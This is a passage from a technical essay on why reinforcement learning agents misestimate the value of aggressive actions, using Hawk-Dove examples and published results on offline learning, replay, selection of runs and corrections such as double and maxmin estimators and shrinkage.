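In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent's own trials can bias it against either action. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the higher variance of defecting would lead a learner to undervalue it. But when an agent already defects most of the time, its rare cooperative moves may meet defection and yield 0. The hot stove effect then lowers its estimate for cooperation and helps keep it defecting. Because the effect favors whichever action the agent has come to regard as safe, an analyst has to know which action the agent tries less often and after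 what kind of results.

### A learner that ends up overconfident

So far, an agent that tries an action more also learns more about it. Lemoine (2018), in *Rationally Misplaced Confidence*, describes a learner for which this can fail. In his model an agent repeatedly chooses how much effort to put into an activity, and its reward is

effort × ability + noise.

The agent does not know its own ability. It starts with a correct average estimate, updates it by Bayes' rule, and puts in more effort when it thinks it is more able. To learn from a reward, it divides the reward by its effort, which gives a noisy reading of its ability. It gives noisy readings little weight.

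The result then depends on how the agent believes noise changes with effort. If it believes the noise is the same at every level, doubling the effort cuts the variance of the reading to a quarter. An overconfident agent therefore tries hard, gets clear evidence of its mistake and corrects itself quickly, while an underconfident agent corrects itself slowly because its low effort produces unclear evidence. On average the agent ends up underconfident, as in the hot stove effect.

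If the agent believes the variance of the reward rises with the cube of effort, doubling the effort multiplies that variance by eight and doubles the variance of each reading of its ability. An overconfident agent makes large efforts, gets disappointing results and attributes them mostly to chance. An underconfident agent makes small efforts, which it considers informative, and soon discovers that it is better than it thought. The agent therefore ends up overconfident on average. The dividing line is a variance that rises with the square of effort, where neither error dominates.

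The general result uses approximations that are good when the noise and the initial uncertainty are not too large. The result depends on the agent's belief about the variance, whether or not that belief is true. In a numerical example of the underconfident case, the average error was largest in the second period, and was still 40% of that size in the tenth period and 4% in the hundredth. Making the agent plan ahead, so that it also valued the information its efforts would bring, changed its average estimate by less than 0.01%.

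An agent ends up overconfident only if it believes that the variance of its rewards rises faster than the square of its effort, which is a rather strong belief. Lemoine considers an agent that attributes the variation in its rewards partly to fluctuations in its own ability and partly to outside events. Fluctuations in ability make the variance rise with the square of effort, while outside events add a constant amount. No mixture of the two rises faster than the square, so this agent ends up underconfident or, at the limit, correct on average.

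Lemoine writes about people judging their own abilities, so applying his model to attacks is an analogy. Effort would be the scale of an attack, and ability the attacker's strength. A side that launched larger offensives when it felt stronger, and believed large offensives were disproportionately chaotic, would blame its defeats on luck and keep overrating itself, however many attacks it made.

The analogy does not extend to every learner in the earlier examples. An epsilon-greedy agent that takes a plain average gives every attack the same weight, however informative the result, so it can't dismiss its defeats as noise. Lemoine's agent also chooses a level of effort in a single activity, while the Hawk-Dove player chooses between two actions and learns nothing about attacking when it holds back. Applying the mechanism to a particular agent would require evidence that the agent discounts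 results it considers noisy, that it attacks on a larger scale when its estimates are high, and that it expects the noise to grow faster than the square of that scale.

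## Recognising training conditions in which the error persists

An agent's own trials correct its overestimate of attacking only if it keeps attacking, learns from the results, and lets them outweigh its earlier lucky results. Each condition in this table prevents one of those steps, except the last, which adds a new error after training.

| Condition | Why the error persists | Sign |
|---|---|---|
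| Learning from a fixed record | The agent gets no new results | It often chooses actions that are rare or missing in the record |
| Actions taken once | The first real result comes too late | The estimate comes from a simulator or a few trials |
| Constant step size | New results keep displacing old ones, so noise never averages out | The estimate fluctuates as much late in training as earlier |
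| Shared neural network | Training on common actions shifts the values of rare ones | The estimate moves while the agent isn't trying the action |
| Heavy replay | The agent relearns a few old results many times | Updates far outnumber trials |
| Choosing the best run | The choice favors lucky agents | The developer reports the same score that decided the choice |

### Learning from a fixed record

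In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed record of past behavior and makes no trials of its own. Suppose a cautious player attacks four times in a record of 80 Hawk-Dove rounds. As before, an agent that learns from four attacks wrongly prefers attacking in 5 cases out of 16. New trials would then correct the estimate, but an offline agent can only go over the same four results. If its designers deploy it with this error and without further learning, it attacks in every round.

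A longer record does not always correct the error. If the recorded player could tell when the opponent was about to hold back, and attacked only then, every recorded attack earned a reward of 4. A learner that can't see what the player saw will value attacking at 4 however many rounds it studies.

When the record contains no attacks, the agent's estimate of attacking's value depends on how it stores its values. In a table, the estimate stays at the starting value its designers chose. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, prove that Q-learning on a fixed record finds the optimal values for a different game, in which outcomes occur as often as they did in the record and every untried action ends the game and gives its starting value as the reward. With a starting value of 0 for attacking, the Hawk-Dove agent would hold back, and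 with a starting value of 2 it would always attack.

A neural network has no separate entry for an untried action, so it computes a value from what it has learned about similar ones. Fujimoto and colleagues call the resulting mistake extrapolation error. Unlike error caused by payoff noise, it can be large even when payoffs never vary. Suppose an agent can put any amount of pressure on an opponent, from 0 to 1. Pressure x yields 1 + x up to 0.7, and anything higher provokes a fight and yields −3. The agent learns from records of a player who never went above 0.7. A network that continues the straight line values full pressure at 2, so the agent chooses it and gets −3. The estimate is 5 points too high although the standard error of every recorded payoff is zero, and another million rounds from the same player would not change it.

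Networks do seem to extrapolate in this way. In *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025), the recorded actions averaged about 0.6 to 0.8 of the largest possible size, but the actions that the trained networks rated highest were almost always at the edge of the allowed range. Layer normalization, which is meant to keep a network's outputs stable, did not prevent this. Where the scale measures force, the edge of the range is the most forceful action available, so this kind of error could favor escalation, though the study did not examine conflict.

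Extrapolation error can be positive or negative, but an agent that takes the highest estimate selects the positive errors. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that offline learning adds a second difficulty to ordinary overestimation, because the action with the highest estimate may not appear in the record. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) uses an error bound that shrinks with the square root of the number of times an action appears in the record. For an action that never appears, it replaces this bound with a number no smaller than 2R/(1 − γ), where R is the size of the largest possible reward. In one-move Hawk-Dove this minimum is 8, which is more than the whole range of payoffs from −3 to 4, so the record puts no useful limit on the error.

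Fujimoto and colleagues tested how much an agent's own trials matter by training two agents at once on a simulated hopping robot. Both used the same algorithm and learned from the same million steps of experience, but only one chose the actions. The other performed much worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged while the acting agent's stayed stable. In another test, an agent that learned only from an expert's record soon began choosing actions the expert never took. A record of only good choices contains no evidence that other choices are bad, so a record of skilful restraint may not teach an agent to avoid attacking.

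Kumar and colleagues trained agents on three robot datasets and compared the values the agents predicted with the rewards they earned. When the agent used the lower of two networks' estimates, a common safeguard, the predictions were too high by 3.7 million, 15 million and 26 trillion. With twenty networks, they were still too high by about 2,500 to 885,000. Kumar and colleagues' own method, which penalizes actions that are rare in the data, gave predictions 7 to 43 points too low.

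*Doubly Mild Generalization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the cycle behind such growth. Taking the maximum over actions passes an overestimate of an untried action back to the recorded action that leads to it. The network then generalizes from the recorded action and raises its values for untried actions further. In a simplified version, the backward step multiplies the error by the discount factor γ and generalization multiplies it by g, so the error grows whenever γ × g exceeds 1. With g at 1.05, the error grows about 48-fold in a hundred cycles if γ is 0.99 and dies out if γ is 0.9. One-move Hawk-Dove has no backward step, so an offline error there persists without growing.

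Newer methods have reduced the error without eliminating it. In *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Huang and Zhang (2026) let trained agents act from 1,000 randomly selected situations and compared the average reward with the agents' estimates. On six robot tasks, the error was between 86 and 341 for a method that keeps the agent close to the recorded actions, between 31 and 86 for the method of Kumar and colleagues, and between 16 and 79 for the paper's own method. The paper does not report the true rewards alongside the errors, so readers can compare the methods but cannot judge how serious the remaining error is. It also does not separate rare actions from common ones.

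The error persists at first when an agent trained offline starts acting again, because it begins by trying the actions it overrates. *Fine-Tuning without Performance Degradation* (2025) examined agents that learned offline and then continued learning from their own trials. After 10,000 updates, an agent using a standard online method had shifted towards actions that its original estimates rated highly but its offline policy had avoided. The study interprets these as actions outside the recorded data whose high values are arbitrary. If they were attacks, the agent would have to lose real fights to correct its estimates.

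### Actions taken once

An agent may get only one chance to break a treaty or disable a rival. Four practice attacks in an accurate simulator give it an estimate as noisy as four real ones would. More simulated attacks would reduce the noise but not correct a mistake in the simulator. Suppose the simulated opponent holds back 65% of the time and the real one only half the time. After a million simulated rounds, the agent values attacking at 1.55 and holding back at 1.3, so it attacks. Its estimate for attacking is 1.05 too high, and almost none of that error comes from sampling.

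Comparing many plans makes this worse. Suppose the agent considers 20 plans of attack, each truly worth 0.5, and the simulator's error on each is independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5. The highest estimate then averages 1.43, and there is a 97% chance that at least one plan looks better than holding back, compared with 16% for a single plan. The agent is likely to choose the plan that the simulator overestimates most.

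*MAD-TD* (Voelcker, Hussing and colleagues, 2024) mentions the known problem of agents optimistically exploiting a learned model's errors. Its agents get only 5% of their training data from such a model, partly to keep the model's errors from spoiling the value estimates. They can keep acting in the real task and learning from it, unlike an agent with a single chance to attack.

The same problem arises with repeatable attacks when a defeat destroys the attacker. Every surviving attacker has won all its fights, so in the running example it values attacking at 4, which is 3.5 too high. A defeat would correct this estimate, but the defeated agent no longer exists to learn from it. An analyst should therefore check whether the agents under examination could have survived a defeat.

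### Constant step sizes

The left-or-right example showed that an estimate with a constant step size never settles. The amount of noise that remains follows from the agent's update after each attack,

new estimate = (1 − a) × old estimate + a × payoff,

where a is the step size. The latest payoff is independent of the old estimate, so the variances of the two terms add. If V is the variance of the old estimate and σ² the variance of the payoff, the variance of the new estimate is

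(1 − a)² × V + a² × σ².

After many attacks the variance stops changing, so V must equal this expression. Collecting the terms in V gives V × (2a − a²) = a² × σ², and therefore

V = σ² × a / (2 − a).

A plain average of n trials has a variance of σ²/n, so the estimate is as noisy as an average of (2 − a)/a trials. For a = 0.1, this is 19 trials, no matter how many times the agent has attacked.

The next table applies this to the running example, assuming that the errors are roughly normal and that the agent knows holding back is worth 1. The last column is for an epsilon-greedy agent with an epsilon of 0.1.

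| Step size | As noisy as an average of | Standard error | Attacks made while preferring to attack | Overestimation at those moments | Rounds spent preferring to attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 9 trials | 1.17 | 33% | 1.27 | 2.6% |
| 0.1 | 19 trials | 0.80 | 27% | 0.99 | 1.9% |
| 0.05 | 39 trials | 0.56 | 19% | 0.81 | 1.2% |
| 0.01 | 199 trials | 0.25 | 2% | 0.59 | 0.1% |

The shares of attacks and rounds differ because the hot stove effect soon ends each spell of attacking. With a step size of 0.1, the agent repeatedly overrates attacking, but in only about 2% of its rounds. This protection disappears when something other than the agent's preference decides how often it attacks. If a training schedule fixes the attack rate at one round in twenty, the agent rates attacking above holding back 27% of the time.

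A smaller step size reduces the noise but slows every correction. An agent with a step size of 0.1 halves an old error after about 7 attacks, while one with a step size of 0.01 needs 69 attacks. If it attacks only in random trials, that takes nearly 1,400 rounds.

### Networks and replay

When a neural network estimates action values, training on one action can change the estimate for another that the agent isn't taking. The network learns from small batches of experience, and each batch also shifts its outputs for situations outside the batch, which *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) calls churn. Kumar and colleagues describe the values of different actions as coupled when one network stores them all. Suppose a network passes on half of every change in its estimate for holding back to its estimate for attacking. If the rules change so that holding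 back is worth 3 instead of 1, the estimate for attacking rises from 0.5 to 1.5 even if the agent never attacks. Random attacks pull it down again, but a cautious agent trains on 19 rounds of holding back for every attack. The coupling can also help, since it lowers the estimate for attacking when holding back loses value.

Voelcker and colleagues tested how well a network values the actions that the agent currently prefers. They trained an agent to make a simulated dog walk and held out 5% of its experience for testing. They also returned the simulator to the held-out situations, let the current agent choose an action there, and compared the network's estimate with what actually followed. The network's error was larger on the held-out data than on the training data, and larger still on the agent's current choices, even though the agent already used several standard defenses against overestimation.

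Replay, the practice of storing past experience and learning from it repeatedly, explains this. The stored actions come from earlier versions of the agent, so the data may never include the outcome of the action the current version would choose in an old situation. Voelcker and colleagues trained agents with 1, 8 and 16 updates per step of new experience and found that overestimation grew with the number of updates. New experience kept the estimates from diverging completely, but severe early overestimation took a long time to disappear.

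Replay can also make an estimate look better tested than it is. If an agent has won three of its four attacks and replays each result a hundred times, it makes 400 updates, but its estimate still hovers around 2.25 because it is based on only four results. An analyst should therefore count different attacks, not updates. Replayed results can also be out of date if the opponent has changed. After such a change, an agent that stores its last 10,000 rounds and attacks in 5% of them keeps learning from about 500 old attacks, and the last of these is removed only after 10,000 more rounds.

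Other measurements confirm that trials alone do not guarantee accurate values in a network. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Estimation Bias with Representation Learning in TD Error-Driven Regularization*, trained agents on four simulated robot tasks for a million steps, with five runs per task, and averaged the error over the last ten evaluations. DDPG, an algorithm that trains a policy to choose whatever its value network rates highest, still overestimated by between 102 and 428 points. TD3, a successor that learns from the lower of two networks' estimates, underestimated by between 23 and 238. Knowing that an agent uses a network is therefore not enough to predict even the direction of its error. DDPG earned almost as much reward as TD3 on one task and about a sixth as much on another, but the two algorithms differ in other ways too, so the gap in reward can't be attributed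 to overestimation alone.

### Choosing the best run

Developers often train several agents, or save several versions of one agent, and keep the one that scores best. This second choice among noisy results can favor aggressive agents even when each agent's score is unbiased. Suppose a developer trains 20 agents in the running example, each with four trial attacks, and then scores each over ten new rounds in which it always takes its preferred action. About 31% of the agents prefer attacking. Their scores vary far more than those of the peaceful agents, so an attacker gets the highest score, and the developer deploys it, 67% of the time. The winning score averages 2.03, but the true value of the chosen agents averages 0.67 per round.

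With 1,000 scoring rounds per agent, the top-scoring agent would almost always be peaceful. A developer who chose by the agents' value estimates would do much worse, because only an agent that overrates attacking can have an estimate above 1, and at least one of the 20 agents almost always has one.

The same applies to saved versions of a single agent. With a constant step size, its estimated value for attacking rises and falls throughout training, and the version with the highest predicted value will come from one of the peaks. To recognize this condition, an analyst needs to know how many agents or versions the developer compared, how long each evaluation lasted, and whether the developer retested the winner on new rounds.

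### Agents trained by policy gradient

Policy-gradient methods change the probabilities of an agent's actions directly, making an action more likely after a better-than-average reward and less likely after a worse one. Many of them, including some widely used to train language models, take no maximum over action values. Suppose such an agent attacks once and holds back once against the same opponent move, and the method compares each payoff with the average of the two. If the opponent holds back, the payoffs are 4 and 2, so attacking gets a push of +1. If the opponent attacks, they are −3 and 0, so the push is −1.5. With both opponent moves equally likely, the average push is −0.25, which favours holding back, the better action, although a single lucky attack still pushes the agent the wrong way. Despite its name, deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) can overestimate as Q-learning does,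 because it follows a value network's estimates.

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* studied how a rare action fares under GRPO, a policy-gradient method for language models. The model makes a group of attempts at the same problem, and GRPO compares each attempt's reward with the group's average, so a group whose attempts all fail or all succeed provides no learning signal. Of 210 training runs, 138 learned the rare action for none of the nine rules, 53 learned it for all nine, and 19 fell in between. The number of groups expected to contain a success with the rare action, calculated before training, predicted the odds of learning it. One run in ten learned the action when about 10 such groups were expected, half did at 35, and nine in ten did at 80. When the action was too rare, training reduced its small initial probability by between a quarter and a half. Near the threshold of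 35, the outcome was largely luck, so a single run could mislead in either direction. The models were small and the puzzles artificial, and the threshold applies only to that set-up. The rare action was also the better choice where the model was meant to use it, so the experiments leave open whether an inferior attack could spread in the same way after a few lucky successes.

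## Measuring the error in a trained agent and choosing a correction

An analyst who can run a trained agent in a simulator, or safely repeat a real situation, can measure the agent's error directly by making it take each action many times and comparing the average result with the agent's estimate.

1. Draw situations at random from the agent's recent play. Picking the ones where the estimate for attacking looks suspiciously high would build the winner's curse into the sample.
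2. In each situation, force every available action in turn, including those the agent would never pick.
3. Let the agent play on, with its learning and random exploration switched off, against frozen opponents. These still react to what happens but no longer learn.
4. Add up the rewards that follow, using the agent's own discount factor, and average the totals over many plays.
5. Subtract this average from the agent's estimate. A positive result is an overestimate.
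6. Sort the errors by action. Within each action, sort them by the number of trials and updates behind the estimate, by the variance of the payoff, and by whether the agent prefers the action.

The average error can be badly misleading if it isn't sorted by whether the agent prefers the action. After four trial attacks in the Hawk-Dove example, the average error is zero, but the estimate is 2.1 too high where the agent prefers attacking and about 0.95 too low where it doesn't.

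### How many plays the measurement takes

The number of plays needed depends on the action's standard deviation and the target standard error. Attacking has a standard deviation of 3.5, so estimating its value with a standard error of 0.1 takes (3.5/0.1)² = 1,225 plays. Holding back takes only 100. A rougher test is often enough, since a hundred attacks give a standard error of 0.35, which would easily reveal an overestimate of 2.1.

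If the analyst mainly wants to know which action is better, testing both against the same opponent moves saves plays. Attacking earns 3 less than holding back when the opponent attacks and 2 more when it doesn't, so the difference has a standard deviation of 2.5. Measuring it to within 0.1 takes 625 pairs of plays, compared with 1,325 if the opponent's moves are drawn independently for each action.

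Estimating an action's average payoff takes far more plays when disasters are rare. In the version where a fight costs 100 and the opponent attacks one time in twenty, the payoff from attacking has a standard deviation of about 11.3, so a standard error of 0.1 takes about 12,800 plays. With only 20 plays, there is a 36% chance of seeing no fight, and the analyst would then overvalue attacking as the agent did.

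### Mistakes in the measurement

The measured return depends on how well the agent plays after the forced action. In the game with an opening threat, the five agents that wrongly threaten value the threat at 2.6 on average. They then attack and earn 0.5, so their estimate is 2.1 above what they earn. Holding back after the threat would have earned 1, so the estimate is only 1.6 above the threat's true value. If the analyst knows the best continuation, both figures are worth reporting.

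Cutting plays short makes an agent look too optimistic because it leaves out later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a steady reward, about 37% of the total value comes after the hundredth step. Outside help, such as a human operator rescuing failed attacks during the test, has the opposite effect because it makes attacking look better than it is.

A single agent's error in a single situation may be due to chance. After four attacks, the estimate typically misses by 1.75 in either direction, so detecting a bias takes many situations or several agents trained from different random starts. The winner's curse also affects the analyst's own results. If the analyst measures 100 equally large errors, each to within a standard error of 0.1, the largest result will be about 0.25 too high on average. Any situation that stands out therefore needs a second measurement with new plays.

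### What each cause predicts

Earlier sections described several reasons why an agent may attack often or misjudge attacks. These causes should produce different patterns in the sorted errors, and they need different remedies.

| Cause | Error in the attack estimate | Test that separates it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection among noisy estimates | Too high where the agent prefers attacking, and larger with few trials or erratic payoffs | More attacks on the same frozen opponents shrink it | More trials, or a corrected estimate |
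| Hot stove effect | Too low where the agent gave up attacking after early losses | Forced attacks raise the estimate | Forced trials |
| Stale estimate | Too high or too low, even after many trials | The error nearly disappears against a saved earlier version of the opponents | Fresh trials, without the old experience |
| Extrapolation | Often large for actions missing from the record, even if payoffs never vary | More training on the same record does not remove it | New trials, or a penalty on rarely recorded actions |
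| Aggression that pays | Close to zero | Forced attacks earn more than the alternatives | Different rewards or rules |

Several causes can operate at once, and the errors they produce can partly cancel when averaged. An analyst who finds a high estimate for a rarely tried attack should check whether its payoffs vary, because sampling noise can't be the cause if they are constant.

### Letting the opponents adapt

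The test against frozen opponents shows whether the agent's estimates are correct for the opponents it faces now, but not whether a habit of attacking would earn more reward than holding back once those opponents adapted to it. To find out, the analyst can do two runs, one with the agent fixed on attacking and one with it fixed on holding back. In each run, the opponents keep learning until their behavior settles, and the analyst then averages the agent's rewards.

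In Hawk-Dove, a learning opponent can reverse the result of the frozen test, which favors yielding by half a point. The opponent does best to yield to an agent that always attacks and to attack one that always yields. If it still randomly goes against its preference in 5% of its moves, the agent that always attacks earns 3.65 per round and the one that always yields earns 0.1.

Aggressive actions can score worse when the opponent adapts. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, defecting against a frozen opponent that always cooperates earns 2 points more per round than cooperating. If the opponent learns to defect against defectors and cooperate with cooperators, defecting earns 2 points less.

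The agent's estimate concerns only its present opponents, so a difference between the results against frozen and adaptive opponents is not an estimation error. Correcting the estimate would therefore not stop an agent from attacking opponents that learn to yield.

### Published measurements

Van Hasselt and two co-authors extended double Q-learning to neural networks in 2016 and tested it on Atari video games. Lan and colleagues say the extension significantly improved performance over Q-learning, and they cite the work as evidence that overestimation is common.

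Ackermann, Osa and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Overestimation Bias in Multi-Agent Domains Using Double Centralized Critics*, later measured overestimation in groups of learning agents. They studied MADDPG, an extension of DDPG in which each agent's value network takes all agents' actions into account. On a cooperative navigation task, they drew situations and actions from the agents' recent experience and played 200 continuations of 100 steps each. They compared the average discounted reward with the networks' estimates and averaged the results over five training runs.

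MADDPG's estimates tended to be too high, especially early in training. Not every run had this error, but those that did ended with significantly worse performance. The proposed method, like TD3, learns from the lower of two networks' estimates. Its estimates were too low, but it earned more reward than MADDPG. The task was deterministic, so the error did not come from random payoffs, which might have made it larger.

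Ackermann and colleagues also varied the number of agents and found no significant difference in relative overestimation. This doesn't contradict the theoretical upper bounds that grow with team size, because the actual error can stay below them. Their comparison pools all sampled actions, so it can't show whether hostile moves were overestimated more than others.

Li and colleagues (2026) measured the error in cooperative teams fighting battles in the video game StarCraft. They subtracted the discounted reward a team actually received from its estimated joint value. QMIX, a standard method that combines the agents' separate values in a network, developed a substantial positive error during training. Their own method, QSIM, had a smaller error. It replaces the single highest estimate with a weighted average over joint actions in which at most one agent departs from its preferred action, giving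 more weight to departures with effects similar to those of the preferred action.

QSIM also won more battles. The median win rate over five runs rose from 38% to 76% on one of the hardest maps and from 15% to 57% on another, but only from 98% to 99% on an easy one. The smaller error may explain these gains, although averaging also makes the learning signal more stable.

In one of Li and colleagues' battles, the learned measure of similarity grouped attack actions closely together and separated them from movement. When a team's preferred action is an attack, the average therefore gives more weight to other attacks than to movement. This reduces errors that differ from one attack to the next, but leaves much of any error that all attacks share. Li and colleagues don't discuss this effect.

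Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, separated good actions from bad ones. They trained a real robot arm while a human operator took over when it went wrong. During periods of poor performance before the operator stepped in, the estimates exceeded the returns that followed by 0.019 to 0.114, even though the standard method already used the lower of two estimates.

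Here the overestimate arose because the operator turned a failing attempt into a success, and the learning rule passed credit for that success back to the robot's mistakes. An agent whose allies repair its failed attacks could overvalue attacking in the same way, even after many attacks.

Liu and colleagues' correction compares the network's value estimates for the robot's action and the operator's action at the moment of takeover. If the robot's action has the higher estimate, the method subtracts the difference from the learning targets for the robot's poor actions before the takeover, with the largest deductions closest to it. Average success over five tasks rose from 58% to 82.5%, and the share of steps under human control fell from 47% to 32%. The method also trains the robot to copy the operator's corrections, so better value estimates may account for only part of the gain.

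### Double estimators

A double estimator uses one set of trials to choose an action and another to value it. Suppose an agent in the threat game splits its four trial attacks into two pairs. The first pair favors attacking only if both attacks succeed, which happens a quarter of the time. The second pair then values attacking at 0.5 on average, because its luck has nothing to do with the choice. In the other three quarters of cases, the agent chooses holding back, which is worth 1. The average value it passes back to the threat is

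¼ × 0.5 + ¾ × 1 = 0.875.

The true value is 1, and the single estimator gave 1.5. The double estimator is too low because the first pair sometimes leads the agent to choose the worse action, and the second pair then gives a correct estimate of that action's lower value. If one threat can lead to a hundred opponents, an agent with a double estimator values the threat at about 0.875 and correctly takes the settlement of 1.2. If the settlement were worth 0.95, the agent would still take it and miss the better option of threatening and then holding back, which is worth 1.

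The double estimator doesn't correct the last move. In the usual form of double Q-learning, the agent keeps two tables of estimates but acts on their average. If each table has half the trials, that average equals the ordinary average over all the trials, so the agent still wrongly attacks in 5 cases of 16. Double Q-learning therefore helps when inflated estimates spread to earlier moves, but not when the only problem is choosing between attacking and holding back.

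Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning*, tested Q-learning and double Q-learning in a single situation where every action pays 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 10. After 10,000 updates, Q-learning's highest estimate was above 0 and double Q-learning's was below it. Both errors grew as the number of actions rose from 20 to 80. A double estimator with independent samples has no bias when all actions are equally good, so double Q-learning's negative error must come from the training process, possibly from the hot stove effect.

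In one compromise between Q-learning and double Q-learning, one value table shortlists its K highest-valued actions, and a second table supplies its highest value among them. With K at 1, this is double Q-learning. With every action on the list, the bias is positive, as in Q-learning. A suitable K in between can bring the error close to zero, but it must be tuned for each task.

*Analysis of approximate linear programming solution to Markov decision problem* (2025) reports that double Q-learning still went left slightly more often than the ideal 5% after converging on Sutton and Barto's left-or-right problem. A double estimator removes the upward bias from the target, but noisy estimates can still rank the wrong action highest.

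### Taking the lowest of several estimates

Maxmin Q-learning, from Lan and colleagues, keeps N estimates of each action's value and uses the lowest one both to choose actions and to calculate learning targets. With two estimates based on two attacks each, attacking looks better than holding back only if all four attacks succeed, so the share of agents that wrongly attack falls from 5 in 16 to 1 in 16.

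The right number of estimates depends on the number of actions. Suppose M actions have the same true value and each estimate has an independent, uniformly distributed error of up to τ in either direction. Before discounting, the bias of the target is

τ × (1 − 2t), where t = M! / [(1 + 1/N)(2 + 1/N) … (M + 1/N)].

With two actions, the bias is 0.33τ for a single estimate and −0.07τ for two. With ten actions, the bias is still 0.46τ for two estimates, and bringing it close to zero takes four. Using the same number of estimates, N, throughout a game can therefore overvalue some situations and undervalue others. When a fixed number of trials is split among the estimates, τ also grows with N because each estimate has less data.

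Lan and colleagues tested Q-learning, double Q-learning and Maxmin on a car that has to climb a hill, with random noise added to its rewards. The three performed about equally well when the noise was small, but Maxmin stayed much more stable as it grew. At the highest noise level, Q-learning failed to reach the goal within 5,000 steps. This favors Maxmin where rewards are erratic, at least when a good estimate matters more than trying the erratic action again.

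Ackermann and colleagues argue that underestimation does less harm than overestimation because an agent avoids actions it underrates, so the error does not spread through its later learning. But this avoidance also produces the hot stove effect, so taking the lowest estimate makes that effect stronger.

### Adjusting for uncertainty

*Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing* proposes another approach, which is to test whether each action is significantly worse than the one with the highest average, discard those that are, and average the values of the rest. At a significance level of 0.5, this gives the ordinary maximum. Lower levels keep more actions and reduce the estimate.

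Suppose three of the four attacks succeed. The estimated value of attacking is 2.25 with a standard error of 1.75, so holding back, at 1, is not significantly worse. The estimator averages the two values and gets about 1.63. Its mean over all sixteen possible sequences of outcomes is 0.97 at a significance level of 0.05 and 1.25 at a level of 0.1, so the level has a large effect on the result when there are only a few trials.

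The test fails when all four attacks succeed, because identical results give an estimated standard error of zero. Attacking then appears significantly better than holding back, even if the successes were luck. Requiring a minimum number of trials or assuming a minimum variance would avoid this.

*Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing* also includes a version that sets the significance level automatically. It runs short episodes in which the agent takes its preferred actions, then adjusts the level to reduce the difference between the returns and the estimates. This measures the error during training, but actions the agent doesn't prefer need separate forced trials.

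Döring and colleagues adjust the correction separately for each action. Their method learns the whole distribution of each action's returns, so it can calculate their variance. When an action's returns vary much more than those of the other actions in the same situation, the method shifts that action's update from Q-learning towards double Q-learning. In the threat game, the returns from threatening vary and settling always gives 1.2, so the correction would apply mainly to the threat.

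This local adjustment helps when no single setting suits the whole task. In the two-sided problem, Q-learning may overrate one side while double Q-learning underrates the other. But variance estimates are unreliable when trials are few. For normally distributed payoffs with true variance σ², the variance estimated from four trials has a standard deviation of about 0.82σ². With the Hawk-Dove payoffs, one agent in eight gets the same result from all four attacks and so sees no variation.

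### Penalties and shrinkage

For agents that learn from a fixed record, a common remedy is to lower the values of rarely recorded actions, as Kumar and colleagues' method does. A simple version subtracts a multiple of the standard error from each estimate, the reverse of adding a bonus for rarely tried actions.

With a penalty of one standard error, the agent attacks only if all four trial attacks succeeded. With two standard errors, it never attacks after only four trials. The penalty is harmful when attacking is the better choice. For example, if the opponent holds back 70% of the time, attacking is worth 1.9 and holding back 1.4. With a penalty of two standard errors and typical results, an agent needs about 165 recorded attacks before it prefers attacking, and an offline agent can't collect any that are missing from its record.

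Shrinkage also makes estimates more cautious, by moving each one towards a prior, which is an expectation formed before the trials. If the errors and the prior are both normal,

adjusted estimate = prior mean + w × (estimate − prior mean),

where w is the prior variance divided by the sum of the prior variance and the squared standard error. Suppose the agent expects attacks to be worth 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. After four attacks, the squared standard error is 12.25/4 ≈ 3.06, so w is about 0.246. Even if all four attacks succeeded, the estimate shrinks from 4 to 0.98, just below the 1 for holding back. As trials accumulate, w approaches 1 and the prior matters less. After a hundred attacks it is about 0.89.

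Smith and Winkler recommend this kind of adjustment for the optimizer's curse. It removes the average disappointment, but only if the prior correctly describes the options the agent faces. With a prior mean of 2 instead of 0, the agent would attack in 15 of the 16 cases, since only four straight losses would bring the estimate below 1. With a prior mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3, it would attack in the same five cases as without shrinkage.

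A hierarchical Bayesian analysis estimates the prior from the data on all the options. Suppose the agent has made four trial attacks against each of a hundred opponents, all of whom attack half the time. The agent's estimates differ between opponents about as much as they would by chance, so the analysis estimates that the true values are nearly the same and moves every estimate most of the way to the average of about 0.5. The agent then usually holds back against everyone. But if the opponents really differed and a few were easy targets, the analysis would also pull down the correct high estimates for those.

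### Comparing the costs

The table compares the methods after four trial attacks, assuming the agent knows the value of holding back. The middle columns use the original opponent, against which holding back is better. The last column uses the opponent that holds back 70% of the time, so attacking is better.

| Method | Average value given to the choice (true value 1) | Wrongly attacks | Wrongly holds back |
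|---|---|---|---|
| Single estimator | 1.50 | 31% | 35% |
| Double estimator, acting on the average | 0.875 | 31% | 35% |
| Test-based average for the target only, level 0.05 | 0.97 | 31% | 35% |
| Lowest of two estimates | 1.19 | 6% | 76% |
| Penalty of one standard error | 1.08 | 6% | 76% |
| Shrinkage, prior mean 0 and standard deviation 1 | 1.00 | 0% | 100% |

The double estimator and the test-based average change what the agent passes back to earlier moves, but not its final choice. The other corrections prevent most wrong attacks, but they also prevent many good ones. Only more trials reduce both wrong attacks and missed good ones. If the agent can't get more trials, the choice of correction depends on which mistake is worse. Where a wrong attack could start a war, it may be worth missing several good ones to avoid it.

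After applying a correction, the analyst should repeat the measurement with new plays and check the agent's choices as well as its errors, because a smaller average error doesn't guarantee better decisions. Networks also need this check because, as Yang and colleagues point out, overestimation can build up during optimization, and a correction to the maximum does not address this.

### When a correction discourages cooperation

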